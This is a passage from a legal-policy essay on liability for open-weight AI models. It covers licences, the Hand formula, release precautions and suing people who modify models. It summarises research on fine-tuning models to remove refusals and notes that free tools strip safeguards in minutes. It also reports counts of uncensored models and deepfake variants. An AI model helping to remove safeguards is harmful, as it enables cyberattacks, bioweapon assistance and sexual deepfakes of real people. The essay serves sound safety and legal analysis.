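- Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, disclaimers do not defeat valid products liability claims for injuries caused by new products. Like the rest of products liability, this rule covers only commercial sellers and distributors.

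European law goes further and forbids suppliers to contract out of product liability to injured people.

If the tenant can sue only in negligence, the result depends more on the state and on the licence's exact wording. Many states enforce agreements to give up claims for ordinary negligence. But in *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court let a parachuting student who had signed away all claims sue, because the form did not make clear that it covered the school's own negligence. Under that approach, Apache 2.0 would protect a developer better than the MIT licence, because it mentions negligence and the MIT licence refers only to tort.

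Courts are much less willing to excuse gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence. Apache 2.0 lists "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as an example of conduct for which the law might not let a developer exclude liability.

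A developer that skipped one test of household advice might only have been ordinarily careless, but one that published a model after its own staff had found it repeatedly giving lethal instructions would be more likely to be found grossly negligent. Choi proposes that people who donate code should be liable only for professional or gross negligence, partly to protect volunteers. If courts adopted gross negligence as the threshold, disclaimers would add little, because developers usually cannot disclaim liability for the claims that would remain.

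### A business that builds on the model

Now suppose the tenant got the same advice from a repair app. After the fire, the app company loses customers and spends months replacing the model. It sues the model's developer for these losses.

Of the three claimants, the company is the most likely to be bound by the licence. It probably had staff or lawyers who read the terms, and it kept using the model. Its loss is also purely financial, and courts often refuse to compensate such losses in tort even without a disclaimer. Section 2-719(3) does not presume that limits on damages for commercial losses are unfair. A business might overcome the disclaimer by proving gross negligence. New York's highest court allowed this in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), after a fire-alarm company failed to pass on a warning and a skyscraper was badly damaged. But a business that chose a free model and accepted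 it "as is" will usually bear its own losses.

Holding businesses to these terms is reasonable when they understand the risks, because they choose how to use the model and can test it for that purpose. But Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that those who modify a model may know too little about it to find and fix the dangers. Vague model cards make this worse. If the developer knew about the wiring problem and kept quiet, the disclaimer would put the loss on the party that knew less.

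### What an indemnity is worth

A stranger can still sue a developer that has an indemnity, but the developer then has a right to recover the money from whoever agreed to indemnify it. Suppose a jury awards the neighbour $3 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the app company and 40% to the developer, so the developer's share is $1.2 million. If the developer had published the model under a licence like Meta's, it could demand that the app company repay this amount. If the company could pay, the developer would ultimately pay none of the damages for its own carelessness.

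The app company might not have to pay. The Llama licence is governed by California law, and its indemnity does not mention Meta's own negligence. California courts ordinarily hold that an indemnity that doesn't mention negligence does not protect a party that was actively careless, although it may protect one that only failed to notice a danger. The neighbour's lawyers would probably describe publishing an untested model as an active choice. The developer would say that it only overlooked a flaw and the app company created the danger by selling repair advice.

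An indemnity is worth little if the person who gave it can't pay. If the tenant had downloaded the model directly and had $30,000 in reachable assets, the developer could recover at most 1% of a $3 million award, before paying its own lawyers. If an anonymous person had removed the model's safeguards and used it to attack a hospital, the developer might not know whom to ask for repayment. Victims seeking damages have the same difficulty tracing people who modify models.

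Williams and colleagues report that those who modify models range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the world. The developer's indemnity is therefore most useful against established businesses, which are also the easiest for victims to sue directly. Some of the richest companies fall outside the standard Llama indemnity, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must get their own licence from Meta and could negotiate different terms.

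### Use restrictions and copyright

A developer might try to prevent harm by forbidding dangerous uses, but it needs a legal basis for enforcing the ban. Open-source licences rely mainly on copyright. Copying or changing a protected work normally requires the owner's permission, which the licence grants on certain conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied free software for model trains without crediting its authors as the licence required. A federal appeals court held that someone who ignores such conditions can be liable for infringing copyright, even if the software is free.

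This may not work for weights, because copyright protects works with human authors and a training program sets the weights automatically. No court has settled the question, but Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than ordinary program code to qualify for copyright. A developer could reply that people chose the data and designed the training process. A court would then have to decide whether those choices made the weights a human creation.

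If copyright does not protect model weights, the developer can enforce its restrictions only against people who agreed to them. Suppose one person accepts the Llama licence, removes the model's safeguards and uploads the result without the licence. Someone else downloads this copy and uses it for fraud. If the developer held copyright in the original weights, it could sue the fraudster for using them without permission. Without copyright, the fraudster may not have breached any agreement with the developer, because they never accepted the licence. The lack of copyright would also weaken the developer's disclaimer, since someone who does not need permission to use the weights has less reason to accept the licence terms.

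Some developers make enforcement harder by combining a permissive licence with a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba does this with Apache 2.0 for many of its Qwen models. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights that the developer cannot simply take back, and Chae and colleagues argue that it leaves no room for bans on particular uses. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that restrict fields of use. A user accused of breaching Alibaba's policy could argue that the licence allowed the conduct.

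Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models that would cover rights other than copyright and include the use policy in the licence. This would remove the contradiction, but they concede that developers would still have trouble detecting breaches and suing people in other countries. They suggest that hosts could remove models linked to repeated misuse. Nobel and colleagues note that running a model at scale still depends on the few companies that control the computing infrastructure. Cloud companies may therefore also be better placed than the developer to stop large-scale abuse, though someone who runs a smaller model on their own machine can avoid them.

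### Whether forbidding misuse helps the developer in court

Even if nobody can enforce a ban, the developer might still cite it as evidence that it took care. Suppose the model in the hospital attack came with a policy forbidding cyberattacks. The patient's family would answer that a criminal willing to attack a hospital would not obey a licence, and that the developer knew it could not watch for breaches. A jury would probably give the policy little weight, because adding it took almost no effort and did not make the attack any harder.

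The family could also use the policy as written proof that the developer had foreseen cyberattacks. This would probably do limited damage, because the family could usually prove foreseeability in other ways, such as with the developer's own safety tests. Chae and colleagues compared the policies for five model families, and all of them forbid breaking the law and causing harm. Such general wording does not show that a developer knew its particular model was good at hacking. A specific ban, added just after a test revealed a dangerous ability, would be stronger evidence of that knowledge.

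Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents plaintiffs from using a precaution taken after an injury to prove that the defendant was careless before it. A developer that adds a ban to its licence after an attack therefore has less reason to worry that the ban will look like a confession. But the rule would not stop people hurt in a later attack from using the same ban as evidence that the developer knew of the danger by then.

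Bans protect the developer more when the harm comes from a business's mistake. If the developer had forbidden using its model for electrical advice, a court could reasonably blame the app company more for the fire, because developers can usually expect businesses to follow the terms they accept. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion similarly restricts medical uses. A ban would protect the developer less if the developer knew that many businesses were ignoring it.

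Chae and colleagues recommend making people acknowledge safety information before they download a model. That would give a developer better evidence of care than a policy on a separate website, and would make it easier to show that the user had agreed to the terms. But the user could then pass the weights on to people who had not agreed to them.

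## What precautions can a developer take before a release it cannot undo?

Before publishing weights, a developer can test what an attacker could modify the model to do, keep dangerous material out of its training data, make its safeguards harder to remove, or widen access in stages. It can also keep the weights private. Licence terms give it almost no protection against claims by injured third parties, so a case like the hospital attack would depend heavily on which of these steps the developer took. Skipping a step is careless only if its expected benefit outweighed the burden of taking it.

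### Weighing a precaution

American lawyers often use the Hand formula, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), to judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the burden of doing so (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare the burden with the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

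Juries rarely see the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists the same three factors. The burden of a precaution can also include what other people lose because of it. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, courts weigh the social value of the defendant's conduct, so a developer can point to the benefits the public would have missed during a delay.

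Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at writing software and finding flaws in it. If the company published the weights, they would be worth $10 million a month in total to everyone who used them, including the company, for 24 months, until better models replaced this one. But if the company published immediately, there would be a 5% chance that someone would use the model in an attack that did $2 billion of damage.

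The company could instead spend three months giving access only to hospitals, software maintainers and others who would use the model to fix their own systems. This would cut the chance of the attack to 2%. The early users would get $2 million of benefit a month, so the delay would cost the public $24 million in total, and running the programme would cost another $1 million.

| | Immediate release | Staged release | No release |
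|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $240 million | $216 million | $0 |
| Cost of the programme | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Chance of the attack | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Benefits minus costs and expected harm | $140 million | $175 million | $0 |

Staging the release would cost $25 million and prevent $60 million in expected harm, so a court should find it careless to publish immediately. Withholding the model altogether would prevent another $40 million in expected harm but give up $215 million, so the company would not have to do so under the formula. A victim's lawyers would therefore have a stronger argument that the company should have waited than that it should never have published, but they would also have to show that waiting would probably have prevented this attack.

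The right choice depends on how much the release raises the chance of an attack and how much damage the attack would do. If a similar model were already public and this release raised the chance by only one percentage point, staging could prevent at most $20 million in expected harm and would not be worth its $25 million cost. If the attack would do $20 billion of damage, a staged release would still leave $400 million in expected harm, and the company should not publish at all. A developer cannot look these probabilities up, so it needs to test the model first to estimate them.

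### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Developers usually test the version of a model they plan to publish, but the results can be misleading because an attacker may retrain the model first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to measure this danger by playing the role of a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

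The researchers first trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and separately in hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

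The adapted model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The extra hacking training made little difference, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. gpt-oss offered at most a small gain in biology over other open models. OpenAI cited these findings in deciding to release it.

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. But their own training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. The researchers also warn developers against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of small steps could eventually make very dangerous abilities public.

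METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2025). OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR counted eight. OpenAI also said it had set internal thresholds in advance for the High level in biology, but it did not tell METR what they were. In court, a test with undisclosed thresholds would be good evidence that OpenAI had looked for danger, but weaker evidence that the release was reasonable, because nobody outside the company could check how close the model came to failing.

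### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, because training it to refuse leaves that knowledge in its weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach the model about biological weapons. Their stronger filter deleted any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training set.

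The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on harmless questions about related biology, which the researchers used to measure knowledge of the forbidden subject, and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then trained these models on up to 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the earlier methods, but not the effect of filtering. Filtering may therefore protect against people who modify a model carelessly as well as those who do so maliciously.

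One large gap was that the filtered models could answer the questions when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A second safeguard helped, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Later work makes the protection look cheaper to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data and the knowledge to train a model could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. In the paper's own experiments, on models that learn patterns in proteins, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations would affect viruses, especially the larger models. Retraining on the missing proteins restored their performance for about $80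 or less, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The main obstacle for an attacker may therefore be finding the data, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

A weak filter may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

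Even an imperfect filter can be justified under the Hand formula if it costs little. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, or roughly $11,500 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. If the harm at stake were $2 billion, the filter would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of harm by six in a million. A frontier developer would pay more because it trains on far more text.

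The larger drawback of filtering training data is the loss of useful knowledge, because a blocklist also removes harmless documents that contain the wrong words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. But that does not help much when attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows how well filtering would work for hacking. The lack of filtering would therefore give a plaintiff a better argument after a biological attack than after the attack on the hospital.

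### Making safeguards harder to remove

Another approach is to train the model so that a dangerous ability is harder to restore. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods applied after the main training have withstood only a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of hostile retraining by other researchers. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

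Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) got better results by starting earlier. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, making the model worse at predicting medical text. In their largest model, which had about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the damage, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, and the models lost little general ability.

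It is too early to say that a frontier developer should have taken this precaution. The largest model in the study was tiny by current standards, and 2 million tokens is only about 15 to 20 novels' worth of text. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

Making safeguards harder to remove also protects the public less than it might seem to, because only one person has to succeed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's. They point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. A safeguard that would stop 99% of users could therefore fail completely if someone in the remaining 1% published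 a version of the model without it. The safeguard would still delay misuse, and it would help most when few capable people had any reason to attack it.

### Opening access in stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company cited the risk of misuse and let selected security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access through its own service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account relies on Z.ai's own statement and does not show how much harm the delay prevented.

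Staging a release works best when defenders can use the delay. Software maintainers can find and fix flaws within weeks, but a country could not develop and distribute a new vaccine that quickly. The length of the delay matters too. Moonshot's planned 11-day delay for Kimi K3 would give most hospitals little time to update their systems.

What a developer learns before release depends on who gets early access. Trusted security firms are good at finding weaknesses, but their testing won't show how criminals would behave. Letting more people use the model through the developer's own service for a period would reveal more about misuse. In either case, the developer needs to be willing to cancel the release. If it has already promised to publish on a fixed date, a jury might see the trial period as advertising.

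A developer could also publish most of a model and keep part of it on its own servers. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a possible intermediate stage, but note that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts and that sending data back and forth slows the model down.

### Keeping the weights private

Withholding the weights is the most effective precaution against misuse by people who download them, but it also places the greatest burden on the public. Ben Brooks argues in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that keeping the best models closed would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies for an essential technology. He notes that developers had already shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Those counts do not measure the modifications' value, but they suggest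 how much experimentation a court would have to consider when estimating the burden of a closed release.

A developer can keep the weights private and still offer the model as a paid service. Suppose that for the company in the earlier example, this would bring $190 million of benefits and carry a 0.5% chance of the attack. Compared with a staged release, the service would give up $25 million in benefits and prevent $30 million in expected harm, so a court could find that the company should have kept the weights private. But if many users could not send confidential data to the company, the service might be worth only $170 million. Keeping the weights private would then give up $45 million to prevent the same $30 million in expected harm, and publishing them in stages would be reasonable.

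### Whose customs define reasonable care

Few juries could work through these calculations themselves, so both sides would probably point to what other developers do. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, whether a developer followed industry custom is evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but doesn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the tugs' owner responsible even though few owners supplied radios at the time, because radios were cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

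Current industry custom for open models would mostly help defendants. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of what a hostile user could do by modifying the model. None mentioned staged release or training designed to make safeguards harder to remove. Some developers may have taken these steps without reporting them, but a developer that skipped them could still say that it did what others appeared to do.

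The plaintiff could answer, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the developer failed to take a cheap and available precaution. Hostile testing is a good candidate because OpenAI has shown that it is possible, but training methods that have worked only in small experiments are not good candidates. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved research problems and urge developers to publish more about their methods and results, but they do not offer a checklist that a court could adopt.

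Tse and colleagues come closer to a set of rules. They recommend that developers test a model's worst-case abilities after hostile retraining, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with those already available. The developer then puts the release into one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone modifies the model. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and a way to receive reports of problems.
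- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as staged release or access limited to approved researchers.
- Red: the model has crossed a line for unacceptable danger. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

They would also set the danger thresholds lower for open models than for closed ones. But they leave the boundaries between the zones largely to judgment, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

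A court could admit a framework like this as evidence of what experts consider reasonable, although being written by two organisations does not make it an industry custom. It would carry more weight if other developers followed it. It could matter most in a case against Z.ai, which would have trouble calling its own recommendations impractical. This may make other companies reluctant to endorse detailed rules.

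Brooks objects in AI Frontiers that developers of open models have little guidance beyond vague standards and "nascent customs determined primarily by closed-source practices". If courts treated closed developers' monitoring and account bans as the minimum for reasonable care, every open release would fail that standard, however harmless the model. Brooks makes the weaker claim that such standards put open developers at a serious disadvantage.

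The Hand formula partly resolves his objection, because a court applying it would have to compare the benefits of openness with the harm that closed controls would prevent. The court could not find a developer negligent simply because a release lacked those controls, though it could ask whether the developer had a good reason for giving them up. Customs written by open developers would have the opposite problem, since those companies benefit from lenient rules.

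The deeper disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is weak. Brooks would permit open models by default and restrict them only on reasonably reliable evidence of an unacceptable risk. Tse and colleagues want a wider safety margin because an open release cannot be reversed. In the earlier example, suppose one expert put the chance of an attack after immediate release at 5% and another at 0.1%, and both thought staging would cut it by 60%. Staging would prevent $60 million of expected harm on the first estimate and $1.2 million on the second. The jury's decision on whether the company should have spent $25 million on staging would depend on which expert it believed.

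Brooks does accept some precautions. He would have governments, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and record why they decided to publish. An open-weight developer can do all of this before it gives up control of the weights.

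## Why are the people who modify open models hard to sue?

The people who modify open models are hard to sue because a victim may be unable to find them, bring them before a court, prove that their changes contributed to the harm or collect any damages. Even a careful developer leaves later choices to these people once it releases a model. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result has little reason to think about who might get hurt if they never expect to pay damages. Businesses that sell access to modified models have more reason, because customers need to be able to find them, which also makes them easier to sue.

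### Who modifies open models

Most modification is harmless. Companies adapt models to their own documents, researchers study them, and hobbyists train them to draw in a particular style. Williams and colleagues cite a report of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025.

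People have deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of open models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one, but three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies.

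These figures are rough because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgments. Other counts use different methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified about 11,000 models without safeguards. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from Michigan Public, reported that Hugging Face had over 6,000 models that people had altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

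Removing an open model's safeguards used to require expertise, but free software can now do it in as little as a few minutes. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new original modified models a month in the 22 months before one such tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

People also modify image models to depict particular individuals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 such variants available to download, mostly on the website Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of them targeted women.

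People make and use models without safeguards for different reasons. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and some users dislike refusals. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could be used lawfully or to cause harm. Some businesses take part openly. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that rarely refuses requests, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

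### Finding the person responsible

The police never identified the attacker in the hospital case, so the family's lawyer might look for whoever removed the model's safeguards and put the altered version online.

The lawyer must first learn which model the attacker used. The hospital's records may show what the attacker did to its computers, but they are unlikely to show which model wrote the code. If investigators recover the attacker's computer or a rented server, they can compare the model on it with published versions. Otherwise, the lawyer may have nothing to compare. Victims of sexual deepfakes have a similar problem. David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, said in an interview that it was almost impossible to determine which website had generated an image (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

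Even a recovered file may not lead directly to the person who removed the safeguards. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the accounts that produced originals also published compressed copies, so the attacker's copy may have come from someone who only changed its format. Another 547 models combined several models, so it is harder to tell whose work caused a particular behaviour. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, though 10a Labs reports that copies remain in circulation. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

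If the lawyer traces the file to an account under a false name, they can file suit in an American court against an unknown "Doe" and then ask for a subpoena, which would require the host to hand over what it knows about the account. If publishing the file counts as speech, the lawyer may first need to show that the claim has merit. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a company wanted the identities of people who had criticised it on an online message board. A New Jersey appeals court required the company to try to notify them and to produce evidence for each part of its claim. The court would then weigh the strength of the case against the critics' right to speak anonymously.

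The court wants evidence before it will reveal the uploader's identity, but the family may need the uploader's records to get that evidence. In many federal courts, a plaintiff who learns a Doe's name after the deadline for suing can no longer add that person to the case. Even a successful subpoena may produce only a disposable email address and the internet address of a service that conceals its users' locations.

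### Reaching a court and collecting the money

If the uploader lives abroad, an American court may have no power over them. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker who lost four fingers in a British manufacturer's machine could not sue the manufacturer in that state because it had not directed its business there. A hobbyist in another country who put a model online for everyone could make a similar argument. The family could sue in the uploader's own country, but it would need lawyers there and might face less favourable law. If the family won in America, it would usually have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and no general treaty obliges foreign courts to do so.

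The family would have better evidence of carelessness against the uploader than against the original developer. The developer published a model that refused harmful requests, while the uploader deliberately removed the refusals and offered the result to strangers. The family's lawyer could give both versions the same requests. If the original refused to help with the attack and the altered version complied, the modification probably mattered.

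The uploader would argue that the attacker could have downloaded one of thousands of other altered models, or removed the safeguards without help in a few minutes. This defence is strong when many equivalent versions are available, but weaker for the first person to publish an altered version of an unusually capable model, because there may have been no good substitute when the attacker downloaded it.

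Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of modifications causing concrete harm. They suggest this may be because a direct causal link is hard to prove, and because reporters tend to focus on misuse without asking whether anyone had modified the model. The small number of examples could also mean modifications have caused less harm than people fear. The published evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

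Finally, the family must collect the money. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of what they recover, so few would spend years pursuing a hobbyist with $30,000. A careless uploader could also file for bankruptcy. In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), a doctor without malpractice insurance owed about $355,000 to a patient who had lost a leg after his treatment. The Supreme Court let him cancel the debt in bankruptcy because he had been careless but had not intended the injury. Debts for deliberate and malicious injuries survive bankruptcy, but a person with no money can't pay them.

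### The judgment-proof problem

Judgment-proof people have less reason to prevent harm, because they can lose no more than they own. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that they tend to take too little care and to take part in risky activities too often.

Suppose a company is about to publish a modified model. Careful testing and stronger protections would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%. These precautions would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so the company should take them. Whether it does so depends on its assets and on the liability rule.

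If the company has $100 million, it will take no care under either rule:

- Under strict liability, it expects to pay 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, if it takes no care. If it takes care, it spends $5 million and still expects to pay 1% of $100 million, for a total of $6 million.
- Under negligence, it again expects to pay $2 million if it takes no care. If it takes care it owes no damages, but $5 million is still more than $2 million.

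A company with $300 million will take care under negligence but not under strict liability. Without care, it expects to pay 2% of $300 million, or $6 million, under either rule. Care costs $5 million, and under strict liability the company would still expect to pay $3 million in damages, for a total of $8 million. Under negligence, taking care removes the liability, so the company pays only the $5 million.

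| Company's assets | Cost without care, under either rule | Cost with care, strict liability | Cost with care, negligence | Does it take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | $6 million | $5 million | Under neither rule |
| $300 million | $6 million | $8 million | $5 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million | Under both rules |

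Under strict liability, care halves the damages the company expects to pay, from 2% of its assets to 1%. Care costs $5 million, so it is worth buying only if the company's assets exceed $500 million. Under negligence, care eliminates those damages, saving the company 2% of its assets, so assets above $250 million are enough. Negligence therefore gives companies with assets between $250 million and $500 million an incentive to take care that strict liability does not. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell whether a company took care. Negligence also leaves victims of a careful company without compensation.

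Anonymity weakens incentives in the same way as poverty. Suppose a company had the full $1 billion, but victims had only a 20% chance of identifying it. If it took no care, it would expect to pay 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. That is less than the $5 million cost of care, so the company would take no care under either rule.

Most individuals who modify models have far less money than the companies in these examples, and their main decision is whether to publish at all. Suppose a hobbyist with $50,000 considers uploading a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack. The expected harm is $1 million, but the hobbyist has only $50,000 to lose, so their expected loss is $50. A little recognition from other users could easily be worth more than $50 to them.

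Lawmakers sometimes respond to this problem by requiring insurance, as most American states do for drivers. That works for cars partly because police can check a license plate and states can refuse to register an uninsured vehicle. Nobody has to register a model file before copying it, so those checks aren't available. An insurance requirement could still work for companies that sell access to modified models.

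### Suing the operators of deepfake sites

Some of those companies are identifiable, and public authorities have sued them. In August 2024, Chiu's office sued the operators of 16 popular websites that turned photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nudes. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) describes how people further trained open image models on pornography and images of child sexual abuse. The complaint, quoted by KQED, noted that earlier releases keep circulating even after developers add safeguards to new ones.

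It was not clear which model each site used. SFist (2024) reported that a deputy city attorney said several sites were based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. But according to LegalReader's *San Francisco Announces Lawsuit Against “Nudify” Deepfake Sites, Services* (2024), he said it was unclear which programs had made the images.

The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) named six defendants and 50 unknown "Does" in the original complaint. The sites operated from countries including Estonia, Serbia and the United Kingdom. In March 2025, after seven months of investigation, the city added the names of several owners it had not identified at first.

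The results have been mixed. In May 2025 a court approved a settlement with Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites. Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and never again run a site that makes such images. By February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis, the city had served legal papers on eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court can issue when a defendant does not respond, against at least three more, and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, at least in California.

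The case shows that authorities can identify and stop some downstream operators, even abroad. A commercial site needs a web address and a way to take payments, so investigators can approach the companies that provide them. Some companies that manage web addresses helped San Francisco take sites down. According to Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, a default judgment could also lead to orders against web hosts and payment companies, even if a site's owners never came to court (Fortune, 2024).

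The city's lawsuit is weaker evidence that victims can recover damages. The city had its own investigators and lawyers, and Briver paid its penalty to the city. Because the city was also asking a court to shut the sites down, it did not have to prove which site had made a particular woman's image, as a victim suing for damages normally would. Even after a site closes, its operator or anyone else with a copy of the model can use it again.

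*New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reported that Manhattan's district attorney had also taken over sites with sexual images of 1,200 people. Victims can sometimes identify the people who made the images, particularly when a classmate made them. In 2024, a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year of probation over fake nude images of girls at their school. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money, but the police still have to find them.

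### Can hosts be made to answer?

Hosts of open models are easier to find than most uploaders, and some have enough money to pay substantial damages. A host can also remove a model or suspend an account. But Section 230 may protect a host from liability even if it does neither.

Courts have read this protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous person posted messages that advertised offensive T-shirts and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received many angry calls and complained to America Online. A federal appeals court held that section 230 barred his negligence claim, even though the company knew about the messages. If courts apply this decision to model weights, a host could ignore a warning about a dangerous model without being liable for the resulting harm.

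Section 230 can protect websites even when a post leads to physical harm. In *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), a man under a court order not to own guns bought one from a seller he found through an online marketplace and killed his wife with it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that section 230 barred her daughter's claims against the website because the claims depended on treating the website as the publisher of the seller's advertisement.

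A victim could argue that a host of model weights delivers the dangerous thing itself rather than just advertising it. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery that a woman had bought from another company through Amazon's website exploded and burned her. A California appeals court held that section 230 did not protect Amazon, because her claim concerned its role in selling and delivering a defective product. The comparison is imperfect because weights are a form of information, and a host that gives them away is not taking part in a sale.

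Hosts that also run models on their own machines have a weaker defence. The uploader provided the weights, but the host's computers produce the harmful text or image when a customer makes a request, so a court could decide that the host helped create it. Section 230 also does not block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims.

Without section 230, the family would still have to prove that the host was careless. A company that hosts 2 million models could hardly test every one, but it could investigate credible warnings about particular models. Similarly, under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. But a model without safeguards is not necessarily illegal content, so the rule may not cover many of the models that worry safety researchers.

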